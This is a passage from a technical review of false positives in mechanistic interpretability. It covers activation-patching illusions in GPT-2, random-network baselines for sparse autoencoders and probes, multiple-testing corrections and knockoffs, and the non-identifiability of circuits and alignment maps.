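With rescaling, both directions keep 100% of their effect. The network has a single output, so its rowspace is a single line, and the rowspace part of every direction that affects the output lies along that line. Patching along the line copies everything the output depends on.

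A footnote in the reply acknowledges that the original code rescales the parts, but claims without a calculation that this makes the apparent illusion even larger. In the toy network, rescaling makes the illusion disappear. The mistake may come from the reply's formula for the lost effect, which multiplies the difference along the nullspace part by the influence of the rowspace part. For the third unit, the formula gives 0.8, the correct loss without rescaling. Dividing by the lengths of both parts raises this to 2, which would imply an output of −3 instead of 5. But the formula is valid only if the two parts add up to the original direction, and after rescaling they don't.

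In the toy network, sound directions pass the original check, but illusory ones pass just as easily, so the network is neither a counterexample to the check nor evidence for it.

A small change to the network lets the check distinguish the illusory direction from the third unit. Suppose the layer has two outputs, one equal to twice the second unit and the other equal to the third unit, and a later step adds them. The network still computes the same function, but the layer's weights now ignore only the first unit. The rowspace part of the illusory direction is then the second unit, which is 0 for every input, so patching it has no effect. Patching the third unit still has its full effect. The check's result therefore depends on whether the researcher computes the nullspace of the next set of weights or of the whole remaining computation.

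The same dependence can cause the check to miss an illusion. If the layer also passed on the first unit, and a later step ignored it, the layer's nullspace would be empty, so the illusory direction would lie entirely in the rowspace and keep 100% of its effect.

### When a sound direction would fail

In a real MLP, the effect of rescaling is easy to work out. Let **r** have length 1 and point along **v**_row, let ρ be the length of **v**_row, and write **δ** for the difference between the two prompts' activations, **a′** − **a**. Patching along **v** changes the MLP's output by (**v**·**δ**)ρW**r**, and patching along **r** changes it by (**r**·**δ**)W**r**. The share that survives is

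(**r**·**δ**) / (ρ **v**·**δ**).

If the two prompts differ only along **v**, this share is exactly 1, no matter how much of **v** lies in the nullspace. Without rescaling, it would be ρ². A direction can therefore lie partly in the nullspace and still pass the original check. Wu and colleagues' claim that the effect is inevitable unless representations avoid the nullspace holds for their version of the check but not for the original.

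Even when a layer does pass on the information, only a low share of the patch's effect may survive the check. Suppose two prompts differ by 1 along a direction the model uses and by 3 along an orthogonal direction it ignores. A direction trained for maximum effect will mix the two, because the larger difference along the ignored direction strengthens the patch. The best mixture changes the output by about 2.08, although the layer's natural contribution is only 1. Removing the ignored part brings the effect back to 1, a loss of 52%. Someone looking only at the loss might conclude that the layer contributes nothing.

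Comparing the rowspace patch with a patch of the whole component avoids that mistake. In the residual stream, the rowspace part of the learned direction lowers the logit difference by 127.5%, close to the 123.6% from replacing the entire activation. The MLP direction fails both comparisons. Its rowspace part lowers the logit difference by 13.5%, while replacing all the hidden activations raises it by 8%.

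The choice of scaling also doesn't explain the contrast in GPT-2. The rowspace part has length 0.75 for the MLP direction and 0.91 for the residual-stream direction. If effects grow roughly in proportion to the size of the patch, leaving out the rescaling would reduce the rowspace part's effect from 13.5% to about 8% for the MLP direction and from 127.5% to about 106% for the residual-stream direction. The residual-stream direction would keep about three-quarters of its effect, and the MLP direction about a sixth.

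As supporting evidence, Makelov and colleagues found that the nullspace part of the MLP direction separates the two name orders better than the rest of the direction does. Wu and colleagues also object to this evidence, because activations can correlate strongly with a concept and still have little influence on the output, so correlations alone can't establish a mechanism. That is true in general, but here the weights prove that the nullspace part has no influence, and the patches measure the influence of the rest. The correlations are needed only to show which part varies between prompts.

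So the check gives a sensible result in this one layer, where other evidence supports the same conclusion. One layer isn't enough to estimate how often the check would reject a sound direction elsewhere.

### A discovery or an illusion

Both sides expect directions like the one in the MLP to be common. Wu and colleagues say so explicitly, but they reject the word "illusion". They see these directions as facts about how networks represent information, and would welcome a well-supported example as evidence of latent causal structure.

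Much of this disagreement is about what the explanation claims. A pathway that only a patch can activate makes it true that changing the activation along **v** controls the answer, but it can also make a false claim that the unmodified model uses **v** to pass on the information look true. Wu and colleagues say that perfect interchange intervention accuracy shows an explanation is faithful under the interventions performed, which is closer to the first claim. A circuit is usually meant to describe the unmodified model, and for that purpose "false positive" seems a fair term.

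It is harder to say which pathways are dormant, because the answer depends on the coordinates. In an appendix, Wu and colleagues rotate the toy network's first two units by 45 degrees. The three hidden values become *x*/√2, −*x*/√2 and *x*, and the output becomes

*x* − *x* + *x* = *x*.

No unit is dormant in this description. The illusory direction is now a unit that carries the input to the output, and another unit cancels it. Both descriptions give the same output for every *x*, so no ordinary input can show which is right. Makelov and colleagues object to mixing a transformer's components, but their objection doesn't rule out a rotation within an MLP's own hidden activations. There, a researcher can always redescribe a disconnected direction and a dormant one as two directions that cancel each other.

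Makelov and colleagues therefore also rely on their argument that an MLP between two communicating components should nearly always contain an illusory direction. The argument requires the signal to remain readable from the MLP's hidden activations. To test that, they added or subtracted a random direction in the residual stream and trained a classifier to tell from the hidden activations which they had done. The classifier was right 99.6% of the time when the change was 10% of the activation's typical length, and 83% of the time when it was 0.1%.

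The classifier used all the hidden activations, but the illusion requires the signal to survive in the ignored part. A separate analysis compared the geometry of the activations before the nonlinear function with the geometry of the ignored part after it. In every layer of GPT-2 Small except the first, the geometry before the function explained about 80% or more of the variation in the geometry of the ignored part.

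If all these directions were real mechanisms, nearly every MLP between two communicating components would take part in the task. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible because known circuits tend to be sparse. That argument is partly circular, since researchers often established the sparseness by patching whole components, which can't detect two subspaces whose effects cancel. The experiment in which a random MLP contained an equally effective direction is the better argument because it avoids this circularity.

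The argument about prevalence also shows only that illusory directions exist, not that they have strong effects. A weak one may shift the logits a little without changing the answer. Most MLPs could therefore contain illusory directions, and these could still cause few false positives in a test that requires flipped answers.

### How the claim changed between versions

*An interpretability illusion for activation patching*, the 2023 forum post in which Lange, Makelov and Nanda first described the effect, concedes that calling it an "illusion" may be a judgment call and that one could regard the patch as working as intended. The later preprint defends the label at length but admits that nobody has a satisfactory definition of a true mechanistic explanation. It thanks Atticus Geiger for help with parts of the text and for "thoughtful pushback on framing and narrative".

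The conference version has Geiger, who also co-wrote the reply, as a co-author. In it, Makelov and colleagues keep the title, the GPT-2 results and the check, but leave out the preprint's passages on why the effect should be called an illusion and why components are the right units. They accept in a caption that anyone who patches arbitrary subspaces has to treat the toy network and its rotated form as identical. They still expect the effect to be common, but say they haven't proved it.

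They also restate the claim without relying on the word "illusion", as the hypothesis that some trained language model has an MLP direction that strongly shifts the answer when patched, but shifts it much less once the nullspace part is removed. The GPT-2 results support this, and nothing in the reply contradicts them. The remaining dispute is mostly about interpretation and which measure of success to use, so it is less surprising that Geiger co-wrote both papers.

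### Further evidence that each side accepts

Wu and colleagues look for high interchange intervention accuracy on new examples, and they also patch at several places to see where the information first appears. In GPT-2 Small, a learned direction in the input to layer 8 reached an accuracy of about 11%. Accuracy was about 48% for the combined output of that layer's attention heads and 69% for the residual stream after the layer. It was 0% for the MLP's input and output in every layer. Wu and colleagues' own method therefore indicates that the name-position signal comes from the attention heads and that the MLP plays no role, which Makelov and colleagues also believe.

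Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream and then confirming that the right components write to the direction and read from it. The forum post adds two such checks. The difference between the mean activations for the two name orders had a cosine similarity of about 0.85 with the learned direction. Tracing the patch's effect through later layers showed that it worked largely through the Name Movers and their backups, about as strongly as in an unpatched run. Such evidence is easiest to collect for a task with a published circuit, because a researcher studying a new behaviour may not know which components to expect.

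Normal activation ranges are a less reliable guide. Grant and colleagues describe a layer that responds only to the sign of an earlier activation. A patch could make that activation far larger than any natural value without affecting what the layer does, so a test that required normal values would reject a sound explanation.

The toy network has a similar problem. The sound patch, which copies the third unit's value from input 5 into the run on input 1, gives the hidden activations (1, 0, 5). Each value is normal for its unit, but the combination never occurs because the first and third units are equal on every real input. Patching along the illusory direction gives (3, 2, 1), where the second unit has a value it never takes. A test that checks each unit separately rejects only the illusory patch, but a test that requires the whole combination to occur on real inputs rejects both.

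## Testing features and probes against random networks

Researchers often judge a feature or a probe by how well it fits the model's activations, without intervening on the model. A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from activations. But a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, may give almost as good a fit. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues found this problem in saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a classifier. When they replaced the classifier's trained weights with random numbers, some maps still looked plausible, so a plausible map was poor evidence of what the classifier had learned.

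### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained autoencoders on the residual streams of five versions of each:

- the trained model;
- the model before any training;
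- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that first represent each token) left in place;
- a control with trained weights, in which every occurrence of a token gets a new random vector, so that two occurrences of "the" have nothing in common.

They sampled 100 dictionary entries from each autoencoder. For each entry, a large language model generated a description, such as "the color 'black'", from the passages that activated the entry most strongly. The language model then received passages with certain tokens marked and used the description to predict whether the entry was active on those tokens. The score is the probability of ranking a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

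The random models scored much closer to the trained model than to the control. In examples from Pythia-6.9B, 16 entries from the trained model scored between 0.63 and 0.99, and five from the control scored between 0.46 and 0.57. The score was also insensitive to the autoencoder's quality. In Pythia-1B, an autoencoder with a very small dictionary reconstructed the activations clearly less accurately than the standard one, but the descriptions of its entries scored about as well.

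The control scored near chance even though it kept the trained layers, while random layers scored well as long as each token always entered the network as the same vector. The score therefore seems to depend more on consistent token vectors than on anything the later layers learned. Many features from the random models detect a single token, which makes them easy to describe. One, for example, was active on "Stark" in both "Starkville" and "Tony Stark".

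Random layers may also create some of the structure that autoencoders find. When Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a small random network, the outputs were easier to reconstruct from a few dictionary entries than the original vectors were. The same happened when the inputs were pure noise, so the improvement can't have come only from the words.

Heap and colleagues were able to separate the trained model from the random ones with a different measure, which was how widely each entry's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew with depth in the trained model but stayed low in the random models. Only the trained model had entries that responded to many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions well. For example, one entry in layer 16 responded to numbers used as identifiers, such as house numbers in addresses, and scored 0.96.

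The claim that an entry responds to "Stark" is true even in a random network. Concluding from a high description score alone that the model learned to represent something is a false positive. In the first version of the paper, titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues suggested that autoencoders give limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. In the current version, they criticise only the average scores and say that autoencoders may well capture more in trained models than in random ones.

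### The dead salmon

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where activity appeared related to the task. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and the analysis tested each one without correcting for the number of tests. With 10,000 volumes and a 5% significance level, for example, about 500 would pass by chance.

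*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the effect in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, after replacing its weights with random ones. The paper runs 300 sentences from film reviews through the random network and correlates many components of its activations with whether the review was positive. Some correlations are significant at the 5% level, although they would probably not survive a correction for the number of tests.

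A probe trained on the random activations also predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not seen. Correcting for the number of tests won't remove a result like this if the activations carry information about sentiment. For example, if each word has its own random vector and a sentence is represented by the average of its words' vectors, "excellent" always moves the average in one direction and "awful" in another. A probe can learn from labelled sentences which direction goes with praise. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the network had learned to recognise sentiment, because a consistent code for words is enough to produce it.

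### A test against randomised copies

To guard against this mistake, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replaces the comparison with guessing by a comparison with random networks:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record its score, T. For a probe, this could be its accuracy on new examples.
2. Make B copies of the network with random weights.
3. Apply the whole method to each copy, including the training of a new probe, and record the scores.
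4. Calculate

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least T) / (B + 1).

The 1 in the numerator counts the trained network itself. If training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 networks, so the chance of a p-value of 5% or less is at most 5%. With 100 copies, the network passes if no more than four of them match or beat it, since 5/101 is just under 5%. A random network put in the place of the trained one would still pass about one time in 20, so the same paper's claim that no dead-salmon results can remain if all the weights are random is too strong.

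The paper applies the test to three kinds of probe, using 100 random copies each time. The first kind predicted the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's average activations. The experiment used 1,000 sentences and measured accuracy on sentences left out of training. The probes beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but they did not significantly beat the probes on random copies at any layer.

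The second predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, for individual tokens in 500 sentences. Only BERT's middle layers passed when compared with the random copies, and the differences from the copies were much smaller than the differences from guessing the most common answer.

The third experiment repeated one by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who had looked for a map of the world inside language models. It used Pythia-160M's activations on place names to predict the places' latitude and longitude. The random copies in this experiment kept the trained embeddings, which alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, about 100 standard deviations better than guessing. Activations after the last random layer explained about 38%. The trained model's final layers did better than the copies by about 25 standard deviations.

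A difference of 25 standard deviations is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it isn't necessarily large. The standard deviation here measures the spread among random copies, so if the copies are nearly identical, even a small improvement is many standard deviations. The paper describes the improvement as slight, and most of the information about location was available before the first layer.

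### Why a correct claim can fail

Random layers often preserve information from the embeddings. The word "the" is an article wherever it occurs, so a probe that can identify the word can get its part of speech right. The early layers of BERT therefore contain a lot of information about parts of speech, even though they failed the test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against treating a failure as evidence that the information is absent. The test measures how much the trained layers add to what random layers would pass on.

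A model may also rely on information that its layers did not produce, such as the name that GPT-2 Small's Name Movers copy to the output. A probe that reads the name from the residual stream at "Mary" might work just as well in a randomised copy, because the name is in the residual stream before the first layer. The probe would then fail the test, but this would not show whether the model uses the name. Other experiments show that it does.

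The sentiment result could also be a false negative simply because the effect of training was too small for the test to detect. BERT's advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers, so training may have made a difference there.

Other baselines test other claims, and the paper recommends reporting which one a study used:

| Baseline | What beating it supports |
|---|---|
| The same activations with shuffled labels | The activations are related to the property |
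| A network with all weights random | Training made the property easier to read |
| Random layers with trained embeddings | The trained layers add something to the embeddings |
| A network with one block of layers random | Training that block made a difference |
| A partly trained network | The rest of the training made a difference |

The first baseline is the easiest to beat, since even random BERT would often beat it in the sentiment task. The paper also suggests rotating the activations at random. This can test a claim about particular neurons, because a rotation mixes them, but it can't test an ordinary linear probe, because a probe with its weights rotated to match would do equally well.

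A higher score on a trained network than on a random one is weak evidence for a mechanistic explanation. Training changes almost everything in a network, so many properties of text should become easier to decode from its activations whether or not the explanation is right.

### How many copies the test needs

With B random copies, the smallest p-value the test can give is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.0099 for 100 copies. That is low enough for one test at the 5% level, but BERT has 12 layers, and a researcher who tests each one has 12 chances of a false positive. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. With 100 copies, no layer could then pass, even if all 12 beat every random copy. The test needs at least 239 copies to reach the threshold, because 0.05/12 equals 1/240.

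BERT's middle layers passed the part-of-speech test with only 100 copies, so that test can't have used a Bonferroni correction over 12 layers. If training had made no difference and the layers were independent, at least one of the 12 would pass an uncorrected test about 46% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and tend to pass or fail together. For the same reason, several adjacent layers passing is weaker evidence than the same number of independent passes.

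Researchers can avoid needing more copies by comparing every trained layer with the best layer of each random copy. If training made no difference, the chance that any layer passes is at most 5%, and 100 copies are enough. But a layer has to be very good to pass, especially if random networks do much better at some depths than at others.

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false positive. An alternative is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the accepted results. (If the test accepts nothing, the share counts as zero.) This is the quantity that came to 36% in Colquhoun's example. The usual method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th one with

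k × q / m,

where m is the number of tests and q is the target rate. It finds the largest k for which the p-value is within this limit and accepts the k smallest. With 12 layers and a target of 5%, the limits are 0.0042 for the smallest p-value, 0.0083 for the second and 0.0125 for the third. Three layers that each beat all 100 copies would therefore pass together, although none of them could pass with the Bonferroni correction.

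The difference is much greater for a large dictionary. Testing 32,768 entries with the Bonferroni correction would take at least 655,359 random copies. A researcher who accepts 1,000 entries at a false discovery rate of 10% should expect up to about 100 of them to be wrong. This may be acceptable if the entries are candidates for further experiments, but not if someone will rely on every one of them.

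### Knockoffs for autoencoder features

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controlled the false discovery rate without any random networks. The aim was to find entries related to sentiment in a sparse autoencoder for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 labelled sentences from film reviews. The method gives each entry an artificial counterpart, called a knockoff:

1. Choose the candidates. The dictionary had 32,768 entries, and Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activity because the method needed more sentences than entries.
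2. For each entry, generate a knockoff with the same pattern of correlations with the other entries. This step doesn't use the labels, so a knockoff has no information about sentiment beyond what the real entries contain.
3. Train a single classifier to predict the label from all 512 entries and all 512 knockoffs, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero.
4. For each entry, subtract the size of the knockoff's weight from the size of the entry's own weight. Call the difference W.
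5. Find the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number of entries with W ≤ −t) / (number of entries with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1,

and accept every entry with W ≥ t.

If an entry is useless to the classifier, it is interchangeable with its knockoff. Either one is equally likely to get the larger weight, so W is as likely to be positive as negative. The number of entries with W below −t therefore estimates how many useless entries have W above t, and the rule keeps this estimate to at most 10% of the accepted set.

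The threshold was 0.158, and 129 entries passed. Under the rule, at most 11 entries can have had a W of −0.158 or lower, because (1 + 11)/129 is 9.3% and a twelfth would raise it above 10%.

The procedure limits the average share of false discoveries over many repetitions to 10%, but the share in any one set may be higher. Enkhbayar therefore overstates the guarantee in suggesting that researchers could report that at most 10% of the 129 discoveries are false. Enkhbayar also ran the procedure with a single random seed, and another set of random knockoffs could have led to a somewhat different selection.

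The guarantee also requires knockoffs that follow the same joint distribution as the real entries. Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The entries of a sparse autoencoder are typically zero on many inputs and never negative, and one of the accepted entries was active on only 5% of the inputs. A Gaussian knockoff is almost never exactly zero and is often negative, so the classifier may prefer a useless entry to its knockoff, or the reverse, just because their distributions differ. Enkhbayar writes at one point that the method makes no assumptions about normality, but states in the abstract that the guarantee depends on the Gaussian approximation.

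The procedure can also produce false negatives. At a 10% target it must accept at least ten entries or none, because the numerator in the rule is never below 1. If only five entries were related to sentiment, it would usually accept none. It can also miss redundant entries, because knockoffs test whether an entry helps the classifier when all the others are available. If two entries both respond to "excellent", each may add little to the other, and the procedure may accept neither.

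Enkhbayar concludes that about 75% of the 512 entries carry no relevant signal, but failing to pass isn't evidence that an entry carries none. The paper also describes entries with strongly negative values of W as misleading, though some negative values are expected from entries that are merely useless.

### Related to the label or used by the model

This procedure doesn't use Pythia's output. The labels are human judgments of the reviews, and the classifier that predicts them is separate from the language model. An entry that responds to "excellent" could therefore pass even if it had no effect on later layers. Enkhbayar acknowledges that association with the label doesn't imply causal importance and suggests combining knockoffs with interventions.

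The null hypothesis is also easier to reject than the one in the randomised-network test. Knockoffs protect against selecting entries that have no relation to sentiment once the other entries are known. Since probes on random copies of BERT can predict sentiment, an autoencoder trained on a random network might also have entries that are related to sentiment. Knockoffs could select those entries without making a statistical error, but the entries would not be evidence of what the network had learned.

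A sensible order would be to use knockoffs to shorten the list and then ablate or patch the remaining entries. Intervening on 129 entries takes much less compute than intervening on 32,768. But this order can miss an entry that the model uses for sentiment if that entry is active too rarely to reach the shortlist of 512.

### Randomising the autoencoder

Another baseline leaves the language model intact and randomises part of the sparse autoencoder. The encoder determines when each entry is active, and the decoder determines the direction that the entry adds to the reconstruction. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary autoencoders trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B with versions whose encoder or decoder stayed random or nearly random.

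They used several standard measures. One is the share of the variance in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces. Another is how accurately a probe can recognise a concept, such as the topic of a news article, from the single most useful entry. A third tests whether changing entries edits one fact without disturbing others, for example by moving Paris to Japan in the model's answers while its people still speak French. These are the results for one common design, with about 160 entries active at a time:

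| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probe accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept close to a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder weights fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues say that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders, with probe accuracy of 0.69 against 0.72 and editing scores of 0.73 against 0.72. The 0.69 and 0.73 come from different baselines, and neither baseline matches the trained autoencoder on every measure.

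Their own significance tests are also evidence against a match. Across three layers in two language models, the trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, had significantly higher probe accuracy in 21, and had significantly better editing scores in 20. Each comparison used only three training runs per autoencoder, so the 19 non-significant results may only reflect low statistical power. The results better support the narrower conclusion that the gaps are often small enough for a poor dictionary to get a respectable score.

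The baseline that does best is also only partly random. Its directions are trained, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that in a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random dictionary has practically no chance of containing a direction that close to a given feature. But a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training can move a direction much closer to a feature. Raising the required similarity to 0.95 lowers the 0.6 to about 0.31. The editing score then fell only to 0.68, which suggests that a dictionary can score well on this measure without very accurate directions.

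Descriptions of entries need a different baseline, one with a random encoder, because they depend on when an entry is active, which the encoder determines. Descriptions scored 0.88 with nearly random directions and 0.90 with full training, but the encoder was trained in both cases. With a random encoder, only about 30% of entries scored above 0.7. The description score can therefore distinguish a trained encoder from a random one, even though Heap and colleagues found that it can't reliably distinguish a trained language model from a random one.

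Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations, each the sum of a few features from a known list of 3,200. They gave each autoencoder the right dictionary size and the right number of active entries. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth recovered 43%. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, so this measure did not distinguish the fourth design from the others.

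## When incompatible explanations pass the same test

An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence singles it out, apart from harmless differences such as the names of its parts. Otherwise, several incompatible explanations score equally well, and more data of the same kind won't distinguish them. For example, variance explained could not show which of Korznikov and colleagues' dictionaries was right.

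*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines identifiability in terms of three choices a researcher makes: a set of questions about the network (such as what it outputs when a certain activation is set to 1), a class of admissible explanations, and a measure of error. The problem is identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest average error. The same network can therefore have an identifiable explanation under one set of questions and not under another.

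### Two pathways that each suffice

An appendix to the same paper describes a very small network. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is "A or B", which is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The network always outputs X, and either part alone would be enough to produce that output.

Running a circuit alone means setting every part outside it to 0. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} then output X for every input, so all three are perfectly faithful. Only the empty circuit fails, because it outputs 0 even when X is 1.

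Choosing the smallest faithful circuit makes the problem worse, because it excludes {A, B}, the only candidate that contains the full mechanism, and still leaves {A} and {B} tied. No selection rule that treats A and B alike can break the tie, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged.

Setting A directly does separate the candidates. A circuit without A predicts that this has no effect.

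| | Output on normal inputs | X is 0, A set to 1 | X is 1, A set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | X | 1 | 1 |
| {A} | X | 1 | 0 |
| {B} | X | 0 | 1 |
| {A, B} | X | 1 | 1 |

Only {A, B} matches the network throughout. Both interventions are interchange interventions, since they give A the value it has on the other input. {A} would also fail Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion, because removing A disables the circuit but not the network.

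Whether accepting {A} is a false positive depends on what the researcher claims. A is enough to produce the behaviour while B is held at 0, but the network does not rely on A alone. Someone who believed it did might remove A to eliminate the behaviour and find that nothing changed. If the question is only which circuit reproduces the outputs, it is poorly posed, because it has three correct answers. But researchers usually present a circuit as an account of what the network uses, and for that claim, accepting {A} is a false positive and rejecting {A, B} for being too large is a false negative.

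### Counting every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched for competing explanations in networks small enough to examine exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed the XOR of its two inputs. They tested every possible circuit by running it alone, and 85 always gave the right answer. The network's 18 connections have about 262,000 subsets, so the test rejected nearly all the candidates.

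They then looked for interpretations of each of the 85 circuits by assigning logic gates, such as AND and OR, to its units. An interpretation passed if the gates were consistent with the units' activations. An average of 536 interpretations passed per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of units that carried out the intermediate steps. After they removed redundant matches, 159 remained, including more than one for each algorithm, and all had an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. Interchange interventions can separate the candidates in the two-pathway example, but they don't guarantee a unique explanation.

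Some of these differences are less serious than they seem from the counts. Suppose a unit's activation is the sum of two binary inputs, so it can be 0, 1 or 2. The unit is an OR gate if activations of 1 and 2 both count as true, and an AND gate if only 2 does. Both descriptions are correct. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. They excluded trivial changes, such as swapping the labels 0 and 1, but did not report how many of the 45,543 interpretations predict different results for at least one intervention.

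As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations increased from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for known algorithms from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced these counts, but the reduction levelled off at about four gates.

A larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, was too big to search completely, but Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many. These results give no reason to expect the problem to disappear with size, though they don't establish how many explanations a language model has.

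### Maps that can fit any algorithm

To test whether a network implements an algorithm, a researcher needs an alignment map, which specifies where the activations encode each of the algorithm's variables. Distributed alignment search uses a rotation as the map, so each variable corresponds to a set of directions. Causal abstraction, the theory behind this method, allows the map to be any invertible function of the activations.

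Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom makes the test uninformative. If a network meets five conditions, some map aligns it perfectly with any algorithm for the task:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer's activations preserve all the information about the input.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
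- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

In outline, such a map works because the activations identify the input, so the map can calculate the value of any variable in the algorithm and store it in coordinates reserved for that variable. Swapping those coordinates between two inputs often creates a combination that no real input produces. The map can send this combination to any activation that makes the network give the output the algorithm predicts. The map then performs most of the algorithm's computation, and the network need not contain the algorithm's intermediate steps.

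Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. In one task, a small network receives four items and reports whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" are both true or both false. With linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which suggested that the relevant variables were easier to find in earlier layers. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps reached over 80% even in networks with random weights.

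They repeated the test on the indirect object task with Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the sentence repeats the first name or the second. Non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. These are clear false positives, since an untrained model has no learned mechanism for finding the indirect object. The theorem doesn't cover these results, because it assumes that the network can do the task.

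The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find it. In the equality task, an algorithm that begins by copying the first item never got much above 50% with any kind of map, probably because the maps had too little capacity. In the indirect object task, accuracy was low when test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. A test on new names, like the one Makelov and colleagues used, would therefore have caught this false positive.

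### What linear maps miss

Linear maps avoid most of these errors. In the 410-million-parameter model, their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance and became nearly perfect only late in training. But a search limited to linear maps can reject a correct explanation if the network encodes a variable non-linearly. Suppose a layer represents "yes" by giving two coordinates the same sign and "no" by giving them opposite signs. No single direction separates the two cases, so a linear search would miss the variable.

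Some models use non-linear representations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that store sequences this way and a model trained on the board game Othello, although the Othello case is disputed. It reports no known example of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. This is only weak evidence that linear searches rarely miss anything, because most searches have assumed linearity and so were unlikely to find a counterexample.

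Linear maps can also give false positives. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes adding a neuron with no causal role to a model. A rotation can combine this neuron with the direction that controls whether a verb is singular or plural, producing a spurious feature at 45 degrees to each. This feature closely resembles Makelov and colleagues' mixture of a disconnected direction and a dormant one. A linear map can also learn part of the task itself, since its accuracy was higher than the model's in some of Sutter and colleagues' experiments.

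Comparing a trained model with random copies doesn't solve the problem when a map is so powerful that the random copies already score 100%. The trained model can't beat that score, so the comparison rejects correct alignments along with wrong ones. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. They suggest linear maps where there is reason to expect a linear encoding, and otherwise some trade-off between complexity and accuracy.

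### How circuits vary with data and settings

Researchers usually run a discovery method once on a language model and report the circuit it returns. Running the method again with slightly different data or settings shows how easily it could have returned a different circuit.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this with a family of methods that includes EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients). Patching every edge separately would take too long, so EAP-IG gives each edge a score that estimates its effect. The score is the difference in activation between two prompts, multiplied by the output's average sensitivity to that activation over several steps between the prompts. The highest-scoring edges form the circuit.

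The Jaccard index measures how much two circuits overlap. It is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits with 100 edges each and 72 in common have an index of 72/128, or 0.56. The average index was about 0.56 when the examples were redrawn at random from the same dataset, with repeats allowed. It was 0.79 for new datasets from the same generator and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts.

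Part of this variation comes from the model. Even with exact measurements of each edge's effect in GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With the faster approximation, it often exceeded the mean.

Changing the settings had a larger effect. On the greater-than task, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 28 and 10 edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that shared only three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Each circuit disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so faithfulness gave almost no reason to prefer either one. On the indirect object task, circuits of 6 and 9 edges shared one edge, but each disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts. An ordinary faithfulness test would reject both, so their difference doesn't show that incompatible explanations can pass the same test.

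Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability from non-identifiability. Unstable circuits can result from too few examples or a poor approximation, which better methods could fix. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 redrawn datasets.

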